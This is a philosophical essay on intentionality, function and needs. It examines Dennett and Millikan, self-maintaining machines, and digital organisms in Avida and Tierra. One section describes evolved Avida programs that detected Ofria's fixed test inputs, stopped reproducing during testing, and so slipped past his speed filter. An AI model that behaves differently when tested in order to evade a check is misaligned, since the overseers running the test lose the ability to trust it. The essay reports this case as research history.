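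The remaining option is descent, but we need function to say which ancestors count. An eagle's wing descends from the foreleg of an ancient amphibian but isn't a foreleg, while both animals' eyes are eyes. Nanay thinks the only relevant difference is that selection kept favouring eyes for the same job but began to favour forelimbs for a new one. He concludes that a programmer's design is enough to explain a computer's intentionality, but natural selection isn't enough to explain ours.

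The circle may be avoidable. We can find out how earlier wings helped birds survive, and use that history to decide which ancestors count, before we decide what this eagle's wing is for. If we couldn't, the objection would also apply to historical accounts of what hearts are for, which don't depend on comparing people with machines.

### Do we know what we mean?

People who believe in original intentionality often argue that our thoughts have definite meanings, whereas the coin checker's states don't. If our thoughts got their meanings from natural selection, there would be no fact about what we meant whenever the history of selection didn't settle it. But surely, they argue, we know what we mean. The American philosopher Saul Kripke expressed sympathy for the view that it would be bizarre to doubt our direct access to what we mean by "plus".

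Fodor can't take this for granted, since he wants to explain how thoughts can be false. Suppose that on a dark night you see a cow and think "horse". Your thought is a mistake if it means "horse", but not if it means "horse or cow on a dark night". Fodor answered that cows cause the thought only because horses do, while horses would cause it whether or not cows did. Dennett replied that this doesn't rule out the meaning "horse or other four-legged animal that looks like a horse". Fred Dretske hoped that learning could fix a definite meaning.

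Dennett also thinks that human meanings can be indefinite. He imagines people who live near a marsh and use the word "glug" for an invisible, explosive gas they sometimes find there. All the glug they have come across is methane. A visitor shows them acetylene, another gas made of carbon and hydrogen, and they call it glug. They are wrong if "glug" means methane and right if it means any gas of that general kind. They know no chemistry, and nothing they have said or done favours either meaning, so Dennett says there is no fact to discover about which meaning is correct.

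This is plausible, but it doesn't show that their intentionality is derived, because how definite a meaning is provides only weak evidence of whether it is derived. They clearly don't mean water or frogs by "glug", and a thought could be about something in its own right and still be unclear in borderline cases. Derived meaning can also be definite, as it would be if a manufacturer stated in a contract that a coin checker is only for US quarters.

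### Millikan's alternative

Millikan agrees with Dennett that function comes from selection, that meaning depends on function, and that we can be wrong about what our own thoughts mean. But she thinks functions are real and mostly determinate, so she rejects his view that interpretation always leaves some freedom.

Millikan traces her disagreement with Dennett to two ways of predicting what something will do. If you know that an object is a smoke alarm, you can predict that it will make a noise when there is smoke, even if you don't know what is inside it. Dennett calls this taking the "design stance". Taking the "intentional stance" means treating something as having beliefs and desires and predicting that it will do what is rational. Millikan thinks the design stance is more basic, while Dennett thinks the intentional stance is, because we use it even to work out what natural selection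 designed things for.

Millikan compares someone's behaviour to a large sheet of paper. Suppose you can see one corner, and the ink marks on it resemble the streets around your friend's house in Stockholm. You wouldn't expect the rest of the paper to match the rest of Stockholm unless you thought somebody had drawn a map. Similarly, a few sensible actions wouldn't justify expecting more unless we thought something had designed the creature to behave sensibly. She holds that we rely on a belief about design whenever we predict what a rational creature will do.

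Dennett's view of meaning draws partly on the American philosopher W. V. Quine, who argued that translation is always indeterminate. On this sort of view, what a sentence means depends on its connections with many others, so we could reinterpret a whole language at once and still fit everything its speakers say. Millikan argues that we cannot reinterpret natural selection in this way, because it has no beliefs or inferences.

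She accepts that selection can leave some questions open. A peacock's tail is an awkward compromise between flying and attracting a mate. When a frog flicks its tongue at a fly, there may be no exact answer to whether its eye signals a fly or, more abstractly, something nutritious. But she rules out "small black speck", because catching black specks isn't what helped frogs survive. These uncertainties are local, so a vague signal in a frog's eye doesn't make the function of its heart vague.

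Millikan also warns against confusing poor evidence with the absence of a fact. Suppose the Panamanian franchise owner dies and a fire destroys his records. We might never learn whether he chose the coin checker for quarter-balboas or just left it in a crate by mistake, but he did one or the other. Dennett says that when the evidence supports more than one account of a thing's proper function, there is no fact about which is right. That doesn't seem to follow if the missing evidence concerns something that happened.

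Metapsychology's review of Millikan's *Varieties of Meaning* explains that she considers conscious and biological purposes equally genuine, because she thinks purposes of all kinds originate in some form of selection. In her view, the reflex that makes you blink has a purpose as genuine as yours when you decide not to blink, though some people think the reflex has a purpose only by analogy. She can therefore compare our purposes with those of simpler things without concluding that ours are unreal.

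### Dennett's two conclusions

*Defending Non-Derived Content* distinguishes four claims that Dennett appears to make: that humans lack original intentionality, that humans have only derived intentionality, that there is no distinction between the two, and that original intentionality does not exist. It argues that he hasn't established any of them for the contents of thoughts. The claims are also hard to reconcile. If there were no distinction between original and derived intentionality, we couldn't say that humans have only the derived kind. Dennett also writes that if anything has original intentionality, natural selection does.

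We can consider two conclusions. One is that nothing has original intentionality. The other is that people and machines are on a par, in that whatever gives our thoughts their meaning could also give meaning to a machine's states.

To show that nothing has original intentionality, Dennett needs at least these premises:

- All our intentionality comes from natural selection, directly or through things that selection produced.
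- Whatever comes from natural selection is derived.
- Natural selection has no original intentionality itself.

The weakest premise is that any intentionality that comes from selection is derived. If natural selection has no intentions, we can't have derived ours from it, even if it explains why we have them.

Parity between people and machines needs different premises:

- Some feature of people, such as their history or their physical organization, gives their thoughts meaning.
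- A machine could have this feature too.
- The feature would still do its work if somebody had designed the machine.

None of these premises implies that anyone's meaning is derived. If the survival machine's plans acquired meaning during its centuries of dealing with the world, and our thoughts acquired meaning in the same way, the robot and its owner would be on a par because both had original intentionality. Nanay notes that people more often argue for parity this way, by denying that computers' intentionality is derived rather than by claiming that human intentionality is, and that some programs already acquire impressive abilities that nobody built in. He thinks his objections to Dennett leave this possibility open.

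If Dennett could show that nothing has original intentionality, people and machines would be alike in lacking it. That would be a rather thin sort of equality, since poems would lack it too. Dennett is content to have poems included. Jafarov quotes a list by Dennett and the philosopher John Haugeland that puts poems, headlines and computer programs alongside beliefs and fears as things that can be about other things. But people would still differ from poems in many ways, and we would still want to know which of these differences a robot shared with people.

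### The four questions

Engineers gave the coin checker its original purpose, and the franchise owner in Panama gave it a new one. You gave the robot the purpose of keeping you alive until 2401, but some of its later aims might come from its own planning or from another robot.

If everyone disappeared, the coin checker would still go into the same state whenever a quarter fell into the slot. On Millikan's account, its function could still be to detect quarters because of its history, although quarters would no longer be money. The robot has to work without observers from the start, since you are unconscious and your friends are dead. If your capsule failed in 2200, the robot might go on searching for fuel, but it could no longer do what you built it for.

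The coin checker makes a mistake when it accepts something other than the coin people use it to detect. The robot fails by your standard if it deserts you, even if it succeeds in its new project. A pilot who deliberately steers his torpedo wide also fails by one standard and succeeds by another. We know that the pilot has aims of his own, but whether the robot does is in dispute.

When the coin checker accepts a slug, its owner loses the price of a drink, but the device loses nothing. The robot, unlike the coin checker, depends on its own success, because it will stop working if it can't find fuel or avoid damage. But you made it look after itself only so that it could look after you. If it stops, we can be sure that you are worse off, but not that the robot is.

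## The self-maintaining robot: whether a machine could have needs

If Jonas was right that needs come from having to renew oneself, the robot that guards its sleeping owner would have needs only if it renewed itself. The next questions are what a machine would have to do to renew itself and whether anyone has built one that does.

Matteo Mossio, Alvaro Moreno, Maël Montévil, Leonardo Bich and others have worked out the idea of self-renewal in detail. On their organizational account, a part has a function when it helps maintain a system that in turn maintains the part. This definition makes no reference to designers or ancestors.

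### The organizational account

A candle flame helps keep itself alight. Its heat vaporizes the wax, keeps the temperature high enough for burning and draws in oxygen. Mossio, Saborido and Moreno (2009), in *An Organizational Account of Biological Functions*, argue that we can therefore explain the burning partly by its effects. They also think that this self-maintenance sets a standard for how the flame should behave, because the flame must behave in a certain way or go out.

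They nevertheless deny that anything in the flame has a function. The chemicals in it all contribute to a single pattern, so we can't assign them different jobs. A living cell, by contrast, makes a membrane that keeps its chemicals concentrated and DNA that serves as a template for its proteins. According to Mossio and colleagues, a part has a function if and only if:

1. The part helps to maintain the organization of a system.
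2. That organization produces and maintains the part.
3. The system produces several distinct structures that contribute to its upkeep in different ways.

A dog's heart meets all three conditions. Oxygen also helps keep the dog alive, but the dog's body doesn't make it, so oxygen is useful to the dog without having a function. A heart that can no longer pump meets the second and third conditions but not the first, which makes it defective.

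Because these conditions concern what a system does now, Swampman's heart seems to have a function as soon as his body starts to maintain it. Reproductive organs are harder to include, since an animal can survive without them. Mossio and colleagues suggest that these organs help maintain a larger system that keeps producing animals, such as a line of descent. They admit they don't yet have a theory of such systems.

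### A loop of three parts

Montévil and Mossio (2015) make the idea more exact in *Biological organisation as closure of constraints*. They define a constraint as something that affects a process without being changed by it over the time the process takes. Blood vessels, for example, channel oxygen to the cells, and a single trip of the blood round the body leaves them unchanged. Over the years they deteriorate, and the body has to repair them. One constraint depends on another when the second acts on a process that produces the features the first needs to function.

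A set of constraints is closed if each one depends directly on another in the set and helps to produce another in the set. The set must also not divide into two separate closed sets, because then we would have two systems.

A hypothetical machine has three parts that wear out or clog. A nozzle shapes melted plastic into brushes. A brush sweeps dust off a filter. The filter keeps the plastic free of grit, which would block the nozzle. The brush therefore depends on the nozzle, the filter on the brush, and the nozzle on the filter.

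Suppose a brush lasts ten days. Without one, the filter clogs in two days and starts to let grit through, and five days later the grit blocks the nozzle for good. If the brush wears out, the machine has a week to print another. After that it can't recover, because it needs the nozzle to print a brush.

The machine has to take in plastic and electricity and get rid of dust and worn bristles. Closure applies only to the set of parts that channel this flow of energy and matter. If a solar panel powers the machine but nothing in the machine maintains the panel, the panel is outside the closed set. So is a plastic badge that the nozzle prints but the machine doesn't use.

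Closure requires more than a cycle. Rain fills rivers, rivers run into the sea, and water from the sea forms clouds that bring more rain. Montévil and Mossio exclude this cycle because the water only changes from one form to the next, and clouds and rivers don't act as constraints on each other.

They mention the thermostat as an artifact that can keep a variable steady, as organisms do. But it fails their test for closure because the warm room doesn't make or repair the thermostat's metal strip.

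A thermostat in an otherwise unheated cabin is an awkward case if frost would crack both the heater and the mounting of the thermostat's strip. The strip turns on the heater and the heater protects the strip, so the two parts seem to form a closed loop. A defender of the account could reply that preventing damage isn't the same as producing or repairing something, and that the strip already had the features it needed when it left the factory.

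This reply excludes the thermostat but makes the test harder for robots to pass, because most of their parts are also finished when they leave the factory. Montévil and Mossio remark that a computer's components don't disintegrate once separated, whereas an organism's parts can't last without the organism.

### Ashby's homeostat

W. Ross Ashby, an English psychiatrist, built the homeostat in 1948 to show how a machine could adapt to changes that its builder hadn't planned for. It had four linked units, each with a swinging magnet whose position affected the currents that moved the other magnets. If a magnet swung past a certain limit, a switch in its unit stepped to another of 25 settings, which changed how that unit responded to the rest. If the magnets still didn't settle, the switch stepped again. The four units together had 25⁴, or 390,625, possible combinations of settings.

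Ashby could reverse a connection or fasten two magnets together, and the switches would keep stepping until all four magnets returned to within their limits. An ordinary thermostat wired backwards keeps heating a hot room, but one built like the homeostat would change its own connections until the temperature settled.

Ashby meant the limits to represent those an animal must keep its temperature or blood sugar within to survive. But a magnet stuck at the end of its range did the homeostat no harm. Searching for a new arrangement may have harmed it more, since every step wore the switches a little and nothing in the machine repaired them. The homeostat could rewire itself, but only to keep a variable Ashby had picked within limits he had set.

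### Robots that find their charger

The neurophysiologist William Grey Walter compared the homeostat to a cat by the fire that stirs only when something disturbs it. In 1948 and 1949 he built two more active machines, small wheeled robots called Elmer and Elsie. They steered towards moderate light and away from bright light. As a robot's battery ran down, its light circuit became less sensitive, so bright light no longer turned it away. It then rolled into a hutch with a bright lamp and a charger. Many robot vacuum cleaners now drive back to a dock when their charge falls below a set level.

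Unlike the homeostat, these robots do something for themselves when they recharge, because they can't run without power. Sachs contrasts living cells with Bénard cells, the rotating patterns that form in a liquid heated from below. A Bénard cell helps to keep its own pattern going but has no effect on the source of heat. A living cell finds and absorbs its own supplies and maintains its membrane. Like the living cell, a charging robot finds and takes in its own supplies, but it doesn't maintain its own structure.

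A robot vacuum cleaner that runs out of power before reaching its dock works again once somebody carries it there, whereas a dog that starves to death can't be revived by feeding it. The dog uses food to repair the organs with which it finds and digests food. The robot maintains its supply of energy, but the electricity doesn't repair the wheels and motor it needs to reach the dock.

### Di Paolo's robots and inverted vision

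People who wear goggles that turn the world upside down or swap left and right are clumsy at first but can adapt over several days. Ezequiel Di Paolo, who worked on robotics and cognitive science at the University of Sussex, got a similar result with simulated robots in 2000. He used the experiment in a 2003 essay on how robots might come closer to having purposes.

Each robot had two light sensors, two wheels and a small neural network that connected them. Di Paolo started with random networks and repeatedly kept and varied the best ones. A network scored well if it brought the robot to a series of lights and also kept the activity of its artificial neurons within a moderate range. Whenever a neuron's activity left that range, the strengths of its connections kept changing until it returned. This applied Ashby's idea to individual neurons.

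Di Paolo then swapped the left and right sensors, which had never happened while the networks were evolving. The robots turned away from lights at first, but after a long time some began to approach them again. Di Paolo had selected networks in which approaching lights went together with stable activity, so changes that restored stability tended to restore the approach too.

This is more impressive adaptation than the homeostat's, because the robots recovered a useful way of behaving and not just a steady reading. But the link between stability and light came from Di Paolo's scoring. If a robot's neurons had settled into their range while it drove away from every light, it would have failed only by his standard. Nothing in the simulation, including the neurons, needed light to go on existing.

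Some definitions require less than closure. *Autonomy and Adaptive Behaviour* (2003) defines autonomy in behaviour as keeping essential variables within the limits of viability by adjusting interactions with the environment. It separates this from the processes that build the body, so a robot wouldn't have to make its own parts. But the robot's survival would still have to depend on staying within those limits, which wasn't true of the range for Di Paolo's neurons.

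Froese and Di Paolo (2008), in *Can evolutionary robotics generate simulation models of autopoiesis?*, later considered whether the methods of evolutionary robotics could produce models of systems that produce themselves, as Maturana and Varela thought organisms do.

### Bodies that can break

In *Homeostasis and soft robotics in the design of feeling machines* (2019), the neuroscientists Kingson Man and Antonio Damasio complain that people often define intelligence as the ability to achieve goals without asking "whose goals?" They think an intelligent agent should have the goal of preserving itself. Science News' *A will to survive might take AI to the next level* describes their plan for a robot that can sense threats to its own existence. A soft body suits this plan because it is easy to damage and can have sensors throughout.

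Suppose somebody builds such a robot and its skin tears on a nail. The sensors register the tear and the robot backs away. The soft skin gives the robot something to protect but no means of repairing it. If a technician patches the tear, the technician is maintaining the robot. If the skin can heal itself using power from the battery, and the robot needs intact skin to reach its charger, we have the beginnings of a loop in which the skin and the battery each help maintain the other.

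Man and Damasio hope the robot would also have an artificial equivalent of feelings. According to Science News, it would have to develop them to guide its behaviour and survive. It doesn't seem to follow that the robot would need feelings, since Elsie got into the hutch with a light sensor and a weakening battery.

Engineers have made more progress on replacing parts. In 2025 Philippe Wyder, Hod Lipson and colleagues at Columbia University described robots made of identical bars that can lengthen, shorten and join together with magnets. The robots can add bars from their surroundings or from other robots, and shed broken ones. A robot shaped like a triangular pyramid went downhill about two-thirds faster after it added a bar and used it like a walking stick.

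This measures how much an extra part helped a robot move, not how long the robot could keep itself going. The robots also depend on people to make the bars, each of which has its own motor and battery. Depending on ready-made supplies doesn't disqualify them, since humans can't make vitamin C and have to eat it. But we build most of our tissues from what we eat, whereas these robots only rearrange finished parts.

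### Programmed needs

Suppose engineers build a robot that makes and replaces all its own parts. Someone might object that it needs to do this only because the engineers designed it that way, so its needs are just part of their specification.

But how a dependence arose doesn't settle whether it is a need. Breeders produced hairless dogs partly because they liked the look of them. A hairless dog in the snow still needs warmth, and it wouldn't get warmer if the breeders changed their minds. In the same way, a robot's dependence on its own repairs could be a fact about the robot even if somebody planned it.

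The objection is stronger against needs that exist only as numbers in a program. The Tamagotchi, a Japanese toy from the 1990s, has a hunger meter, and the creature on the screen dies if its owner doesn't keep the meter topped up by pressing buttons. The programmers could have deleted the meter and the toy would have worked just as well. The makers of a robot vacuum cleaner can change the battery level at which it returns to its dock, but they can't write a program that lets it run without power.

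The limits in Ashby's homeostat and the ranges for Di Paolo's neurons are more like the hunger meter, while the vacuum cleaner really does depend on electricity. But dependence alone is a very weak kind of need, since even a car needs oil and a flame needs wax. We already believe that being cold matters to the dog, so its case shows that a need can matter to something even if somebody else caused it, but not that a robot's needs matter to the robot.

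### Nahas on action, artifacts and norms

Nahas, who calls the organizational account the "Autonomy Theory", thinks it has problems with action, artifact function and norms. He doesn't claim that any of these problems refutes it.

The account has difficulty explaining some actions because it allows organisms only one basic goal, which is to go on existing. People whistle, which doesn't help them survive, and smoke, which makes survival less likely. Salmon die after swimming upriver to spawn. A robot firefighter that made all its own parts would raise the same problem. If it ran into a burning house to rescue a child and melted, the rescue would count as a failure under this account unless it helped to maintain some larger system.

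Habits may be able to maintain themselves too. Acting in a certain way may make it easier to act that way again, so a habit could have a goal other than the body's survival. In *Robotics Inspired in the Organism* (2010), Di Paolo asks whether habits might be higher forms of autonomous identity, and returns to his experiments on distorted vision.

Nahas objects that this gives actions the wrong goals. Someone who waves at a waiter wants the waiter's attention, not the ability to wave again. He also thinks that it assigns the goal to the habit, when it is the diner who wants the bill. A habit with its own goal would be more like alien hand syndrome, in which a patient's hand acts against the patient's will.

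Barandiaran and Rama, in *Sensorimotor teleology and goal-directedness*, argue that an action goes wrong when it fails to fit with the agent's other goals and ways of acting. In their main example, an infant who has found a toy several times in one place mistakenly reaches there again, even though she has just seen someone hide it somewhere else. If the standard of success lies in how an agent's goals fit together, a robot might have such a standard without repairing its body, though we would still have to show that it had goals and not just settings.

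The organizational account works best for artifacts when an animal maintains something that helps to maintain the animal. Beavers, for example, repair the dams that protect them. But a stone that someone uses as a hammer would last at least as long if nobody used it. We could say that a knife exists because its maker foresaw that it would cut, but then the account would have to explain the maker's intention.

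A mechanical heart keeps a patient alive, but the patient's body doesn't produce or repair it. By the second condition, it therefore has no function in the body, although it is useful in the way that oxygen is. Likewise, an engineer would find it strange that the brush in our three-part machine has a function but the motor that moves it doesn't, unless the machine also maintains the motor. Mossio and colleagues expected their account to cover artifacts eventually, but left them for later work.

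The problem with norms concerns the word "must". Mossio and colleagues say that a living system must behave in certain ways because otherwise it would cease to exist. Nahas reports that Luca Corti accepts that organisms depend on such behaviour but denies that this shows anything about what they ought to do. If a dog's heart stops, the dog will die. To conclude that the heart ought to keep beating, we also have to assume that it is good for the dog to live.

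This is close to Searle's complaint that a purely causal definition leaves out what makes something a failure. The flame makes the problem worse, because Mossio and colleagues think that it too sets a standard for its own activity. If a flame can fall short of that standard without anything being bad for it, perhaps a robot can too.

Nahas prefers to start with how organisms flexibly adjust their behaviour to what their surroundings offer. He admits that this approach assumes the goals that the organizational account is meant to explain. Even if he is right that organisms' goals cannot all be reduced to self-maintenance, the organizational account could therefore still be right about how organisms maintain themselves.

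### The four questions

Suppose the owner of our three-part machine built it to make brushes for sale and arranged for every tenth brush to clean the filter. On the organizational account, the cleaning brush has its function because of how the parts now depend on one another, rather than because he planned it.

If everyone disappeared, nobody would be left to buy brushes, but the machine would keep running as long as its plastic and sunlight lasted. On the organizational account, the tenth brush would still be for cleaning the filter. This purpose would be intrinsic in the weaker sense, since it would depend only on the machine's self-maintaining loop.

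The loop's standard of failure could conflict with the owner's. Suppose he wanted the machine to jam after a year so that customers would have to buy a new model. If it still printed clean brushes in the second year, it would have failed by his standard, even though each part was doing what the others needed.

When the nozzle jams permanently, the machine can no longer keep itself going. It is harder to say whether the machine has lost anything. Someone who thinks a flame loses nothing when it goes out will want to know how a nozzle, a brush and a filter would make the machine any different.

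## Digital organisms: functions that evolve inside a computer

Digital organisms are computer programs that copy themselves and compete with their own copies. They can't repair themselves, unlike the machine with the nozzle, brush and filter, which keeps itself going but has no offspring. If such programs spread because of what they do, as hearts did, then on historical accounts such as Millikan's, parts of them might have functions that no designer or user gave them.

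### How Avida works

According to *Evolving Digital Ecological Networks*, the most widely used system for studying digital organisms is Avida, which Christoph Adami, Charles Ofria and C. Titus Brown created at the California Institute of Technology in 1993. In 2003, Adami and Ofria used it with the microbiologist Richard Lenski and the philosopher Robert Pennock to study how complicated abilities evolve. Their paper, *The evolutionary origin of complex features*, describes the set-up.

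An Avida program is a ring of instructions drawn from 26 kinds. Each program has its own simulated processor, which carries out the instructions one at a time. Some of these instructions copy the program into a new block of memory and split off the copy as a separate program.

The copying is deliberately unreliable. Each instruction has a 1 in 400 chance of changing into another, and each copy has a 1 in 20 chance of gaining an instruction and a 1 in 20 chance of losing one. A program of 50 instructions therefore makes about one error in every four or five copies.

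The programs occupy a grid with room for 3,600. A new copy goes into its parent's square or a neighbouring one and replaces whatever was there, so programs that copy themselves quickly tend to displace slower ones. How quickly a program copies itself depends partly on how much processor time it gets. Avida allots this time in proportion to the program's length, and gives extra time to programs that perform certain logic operations.

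To perform an operation, a program reads in strings of 32 zeros and ones, works on them and outputs a result. Avida provides only one logic instruction, "nand". It compares two strings place by place and gives 0 where both have a 1, and 1 everywhere else. To perform any other operation, a program has to combine nands with instructions that move the strings around. The hardest operation in the experiment was EQU, short for "equals", which gives 1 wherever two strings agree and 0 wherever they differ. It takes at least five nands. Here is one way to do it, with strings of four digits instead of 32:

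| Step | What the program does | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Input | Reads in X and Y | X = 1100, Y = 1010 |
| 1 | Nands X with Y | 0111 |
| 2 | Nands X with the result of step 1 | 1011 |
| 3 | Nands Y with the result of step 1 | 1101 |
| 4 | Nands the results of steps 2 and 3 | 0110 |
| 5 | Nands the result of step 4 with itself | 1001 |

X and Y agree in the first and last places, so 1001 is correct.

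Lenski and colleagues rewarded nine operations. Each of the two easiest doubled a program's processor time, and EQU multiplied it by 32. A program could earn each reward only once in its life, and only by getting all 32 digits right. The rewards multiplied together, so a program that performed all nine operations would get over 33 million times as much processor time as a program of the same length that performed none.

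### The experiment of 2003

The researchers started 50 populations with identical copies of an ancestor that could reproduce but couldn't perform any of the operations. Fifteen of its 50 instructions did the copying, and the other 35 did nothing. The populations evolved for about 16,000 generations at the ancestor's rate of reproduction. By the end, 23 of the 50 populations had evolved EQU.

In another 50 populations, EQU earned extra time but the simpler operations earned nothing. None of these populations evolved EQU, although they produced more distinct programs on average than the others (21.5 million against 12.2 million). Withholding the rewards for only one or two of the simpler operations had much less effect, and 124 of 360 such populations still evolved EQU. It seems that EQU evolved from parts that were already useful for something else, but that no particular part was essential.

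Lenski and colleagues expected some readers to object that they had rigged the experiment by rewarding the steps toward EQU. They answered that evolutionary theory requires useful intermediate steps, and that EQU never evolved without them. This is a good answer to the question of how complicated features can evolve, which is separate from the question of whether such features are *for* anything.

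To find out how EQU worked in one population, the researchers took the first program that performed it, which had 60 instructions, and replaced each instruction in turn with a blank. In 35 cases the program could no longer perform EQU. The program also needed 22 of those 35 instructions for simpler operations.

The mutation that produced EQU changed only one instruction. The mutation just before it had destroyed the program's ability to perform NAND and cut its rate of reproduction by more than half. But when the researchers reversed this harmful mutation, the program could no longer perform EQU.

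The knock-out test can miss some of the instructions that contribute to an operation. In another population, EQU seemed to depend on only 17 instructions, fewer than the 19 in the shortest EQU program the researchers could write by hand. When they blanked one part of the evolved program, another part could sometimes take over, as one of Cummins's kidneys could take over from the other.

### Whether the evolved sequence has a proper function

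The knock-out test shows what each instruction contributes to performing EQU, which is the instruction's causal-role function in Cummins's sense, but not why the instruction is there. Eight of the 35 instructions came unchanged from the ancestor, which couldn't perform EQU or anything else on the list, so helping with EQU can't be why they were originally there.

To establish a proper function in Millikan's sense, we also need to know the trait's history. Biologists have to reconstruct the history of hearts from fossils and living animals, but Avida's researchers could identify every mutation between the ancestor and the final program.

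The first program to perform EQU had no ancestors that performed it. On Millikan's definition, performing EQU was therefore not yet the function of its EQU sequence, just as pumping was not yet the function of the first heart. But its descendants inherited copies of the sequence, and these descendants exist partly because the sequence gave their ancestors more processor time. In 20 of the 23 populations, the mutation that produced EQU damaged something else and would have been harmful if EQU had not been rewarded, so we can be fairly sure that it spread because of EQU rather than some other benefit.

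The history also determines what counts as failure. Suppose that, hundreds of generations later, a copying error changes one of the instructions that EQU depends on. The new program outputs the wrong string and gets less processor time, and its neighbours' offspring soon replace it. On the historical accounts, its EQU sequence has malfunctioned, even if the researchers never look at that part of the run.

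### The chosen environment

One could object that EQU was useful only because four researchers chose to reward it. If they had chosen a different operation, programs would have evolved to perform that instead. Perhaps, then, performing EQU is the sequence's purpose only relative to those researchers.

Selective breeding is a useful comparison. Greyhounds have deep chests, with room for a large heart and lungs, partly because breeders chose fast dogs. But if the breeders had believed that long noses made their dogs fast, deep chests would still have spread because they helped the dogs run. A breeder's wishes can therefore help to cause a function without determining which part has it.

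Avida's researchers also have less control than dog breeders, who decide which dogs mate. The International Society for Artificial Life points out that breeders would choose exactly how many puppies each dog had if they could, whereas in most digital evolution the number of offspring depends on how well a program survives and reproduces, and on luck. Some engineers use a method closer to breeding. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) describes how a researcher might score simulated robots by how far they walk before falling over, and have the computer breed from the best. Avida's programs instead copy themselves, though the list of rewards affects how fast.

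To see whether the function depends on what the researchers want or on what their list does, suppose they had mistakenly typed the largest reward next to NOR, an easier operation, instead of EQU. Programs that performed NOR would have spread. On the historical accounts, the evolved sequence would be for performing NOR, although everyone in the laboratory wanted EQU. In *Digital Evolution*, Adami recalls a somewhat similar problem from Avida's early days. The team would leave the system running overnight and find "weird things" in the morning because a bug had sent evolution in a strange direction.

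Programs can also evolve abilities that no one specified in advance. *A Case Study of the De Novo Evolution of a Complex Odometric Behavior* describes Avida programs that evolved a way of counting their steps. This completely surprised the researchers, who hadn't designed the task to require measuring distance.

Wants can be part of natural selection too. Suppose a plant's berries became red because birds noticed red ones and spread their seeds. The birds' appetites help to explain the colour, but no bird assigned it a function. If the historical accounts are right about the berries, then a function isn't observer-relative just because somebody's wants helped to shape the environment where it evolved.

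### Tierra

Before Avida, the biologist Thomas Ray built Tierra, which had no list of rewards. In *An Approach to the Synthesis of Life* (1991), Ray explains that he wanted to synthesize life rather than simulate it. He thought programs could evolve freely only if they copied themselves and nobody fixed in advance what would count as success.

Tierra's programs share a block of memory with room for 60,000 instructions. They take turns using the processor, and random errors change their instructions. When the memory is about 80% full, a part of the system called the "reaper" starts deleting programs, generally the oldest and those that have made the most errors. Ray began with a single program of 80 instructions that could only copy itself. He had written it to help him debug the system.

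Programs in Tierra can't overwrite one another, but they can run one another's code. A program finds its own copying routine by searching nearby memory for a four-instruction marker. In one case, a mutation changed this marker into the one that shows where a program ends. The program then measured its length as 45 instructions instead of 80 and copied only those 45, leaving out the copying routine.

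The resulting short program can't reproduce on its own. But if a full-length program is nearby, the short one's search for a copying routine finds its neighbour's, and it uses that routine to copy itself. Ray called such programs parasites. They don't damage their hosts directly, but they compete with them for space very successfully because they have less to copy.

Other programs then evolved resistance to these parasites, and some parasites evolved ways around the resistance. Ray also found "hyper-parasites", which drove the parasites to extinction. When a parasite runs a hyper-parasite's copying routine, the routine keeps control of the parasite's processor and resets it so that it makes copies of the hyper-parasite from then on.

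It is natural to say that this part of a hyper-parasite is for taking over parasites' processors. Its ancestors seem to have spread partly because they did this, though nobody had set a reward for it. Ray couldn't have had hyper-parasites in mind when he wrote the first program, because no parasites existed yet.

Ray did choose how often mutations would occur, what the reaper would delete, and a setting that determined whether long or short programs had the advantage in processor time. So someone might say that Tierra's functions are relative to him because he chose the world in which they evolved.

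But someone can choose a world without deciding what the things in it are for. Suppose an engineer floods a valley to make a reservoir, and over the next hundred thousand years some of the mice nearby evolve webbed feet. She made swimming useful, but she didn't give the feet their function. If we called that function relative to her, we would have to say something different about webbed feet on mice beside a natural lake, even though they might have evolved for the same reason.

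This answers the charge that evolved programs have functions only because somebody chose their environment. It doesn't answer Searle, who thinks even the heart's function is relative to us. If the answer works, the EQU sequence has a function in the same sense that the heart does, and Searle can say that both functions are relative to us.

### Programs that stopped copying when Ofria tested them

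Evolution sometimes produces the opposite of what the experimenter wants. Lehman and colleagues report a case from Ofria's work on programs with high mutation rates. He wanted to study how such programs become robust, meaning that mutations harm them less. Their speed of reproduction was a distraction, because programs can also succeed by performing operations that earn more processor time, so he tried to prevent any increase in speed.

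Whenever a mutation occurred, Ofria's system paused and measured how fast the mutant reproduced in a separate test environment. If the mutant reproduced faster than its parent, the system deleted it. At first this seemed to work, but later the main population's reproduction rate began to rise again.

Ofria discovered that he had been giving the programs the same inputs in every test. Programs had evolved that stopped copying themselves when those inputs appeared. They scored zero for speed in the test, so the system let them into the main population, where they reproduced quickly.

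Ofria changed the test so that its inputs varied as they did in the main population. The programs kept getting faster, because some now performed the speed-increasing operations only some of the time. A program that performed them half the time had a 50% chance of passing the test. Ofria solved the problem by comparing each program's speed with that of its ancestors while it was running, and deleting any that had become faster.

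Lehman and colleagues say that the programs were in effect "playing dead". This is as-if talk, since nobody supposes that the programs wanted to deceive Ofria. Yet there is good reason to say that stopping on the test inputs had a function, because it spread by getting programs through the test. It spread against the wishes of Ofria, who had designed the test, so its function did not come from his intention.

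### The wall that runs a word processor

So far we have taken for granted that there are programs in the computer. Searle doubts this. Searle (1990), in *Is the Brain a Digital Computer?*, and again in *The Rediscovery of the Mind* two years later, argues that nothing is a computer except relative to an observer. His argument goes roughly like this:

1. According to the standard definition, something is a digital computer if we can treat its states as zeros and ones, and its changes as the steps of a program.
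2. Being a zero or a one isn't a physical property, as mass is. It might be a voltage in one machine and the position of a cog in another.
3. So a physical state is a zero or a one only because somebody treats it as one.
4. So whether something is running a program depends on an observer.

Searle was writing about the brain, but if he is right, his argument also applies to Avida. Without an observer, the computer would contain electric currents but no instructions, copying errors or EQU. He says the zeros and ones have no causal powers because they exist only "in the eyes of the beholder". If so, they can't make one program spread faster than another.

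To show how little the standard definition requires, Searle claims that the wall behind him is running WordStar, a word processor popular in the 1980s. The wall has so many moving molecules that some pattern in their movements must match the structure of the program. He adds that a big enough wall is running every program.

A tiny program that goes through four states, A, B, A, C, shows how the trick works. Over four seconds, the wall's molecules take up four different arrangements. We label the first and third A, the second B and the fourth C. Under these labels, the wall has gone through the program's states in the right order. We could label the arrangements of molecules in a bucket of water the same way.

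The usual reply is that a system runs a program only if each of its states causes the next and different inputs would lead to different states in the way the program specifies. If a typist using WordStar presses K instead of J, a K appears on the screen. Our labels for the wall cover only the states it actually went through, so they don't specify what the wall would have done if someone had "typed" K, or even what would count as typing it.

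Avida's computer meets this stricter requirement. When Lenski and colleagues blanked an instruction, they changed something in the machine and observed the result. A program that performs EQU must also give the right answer for any strings it reads in. Nobody could do a knock-out test on the wall, because the labels don't pick out any part of it as the instruction to remove.

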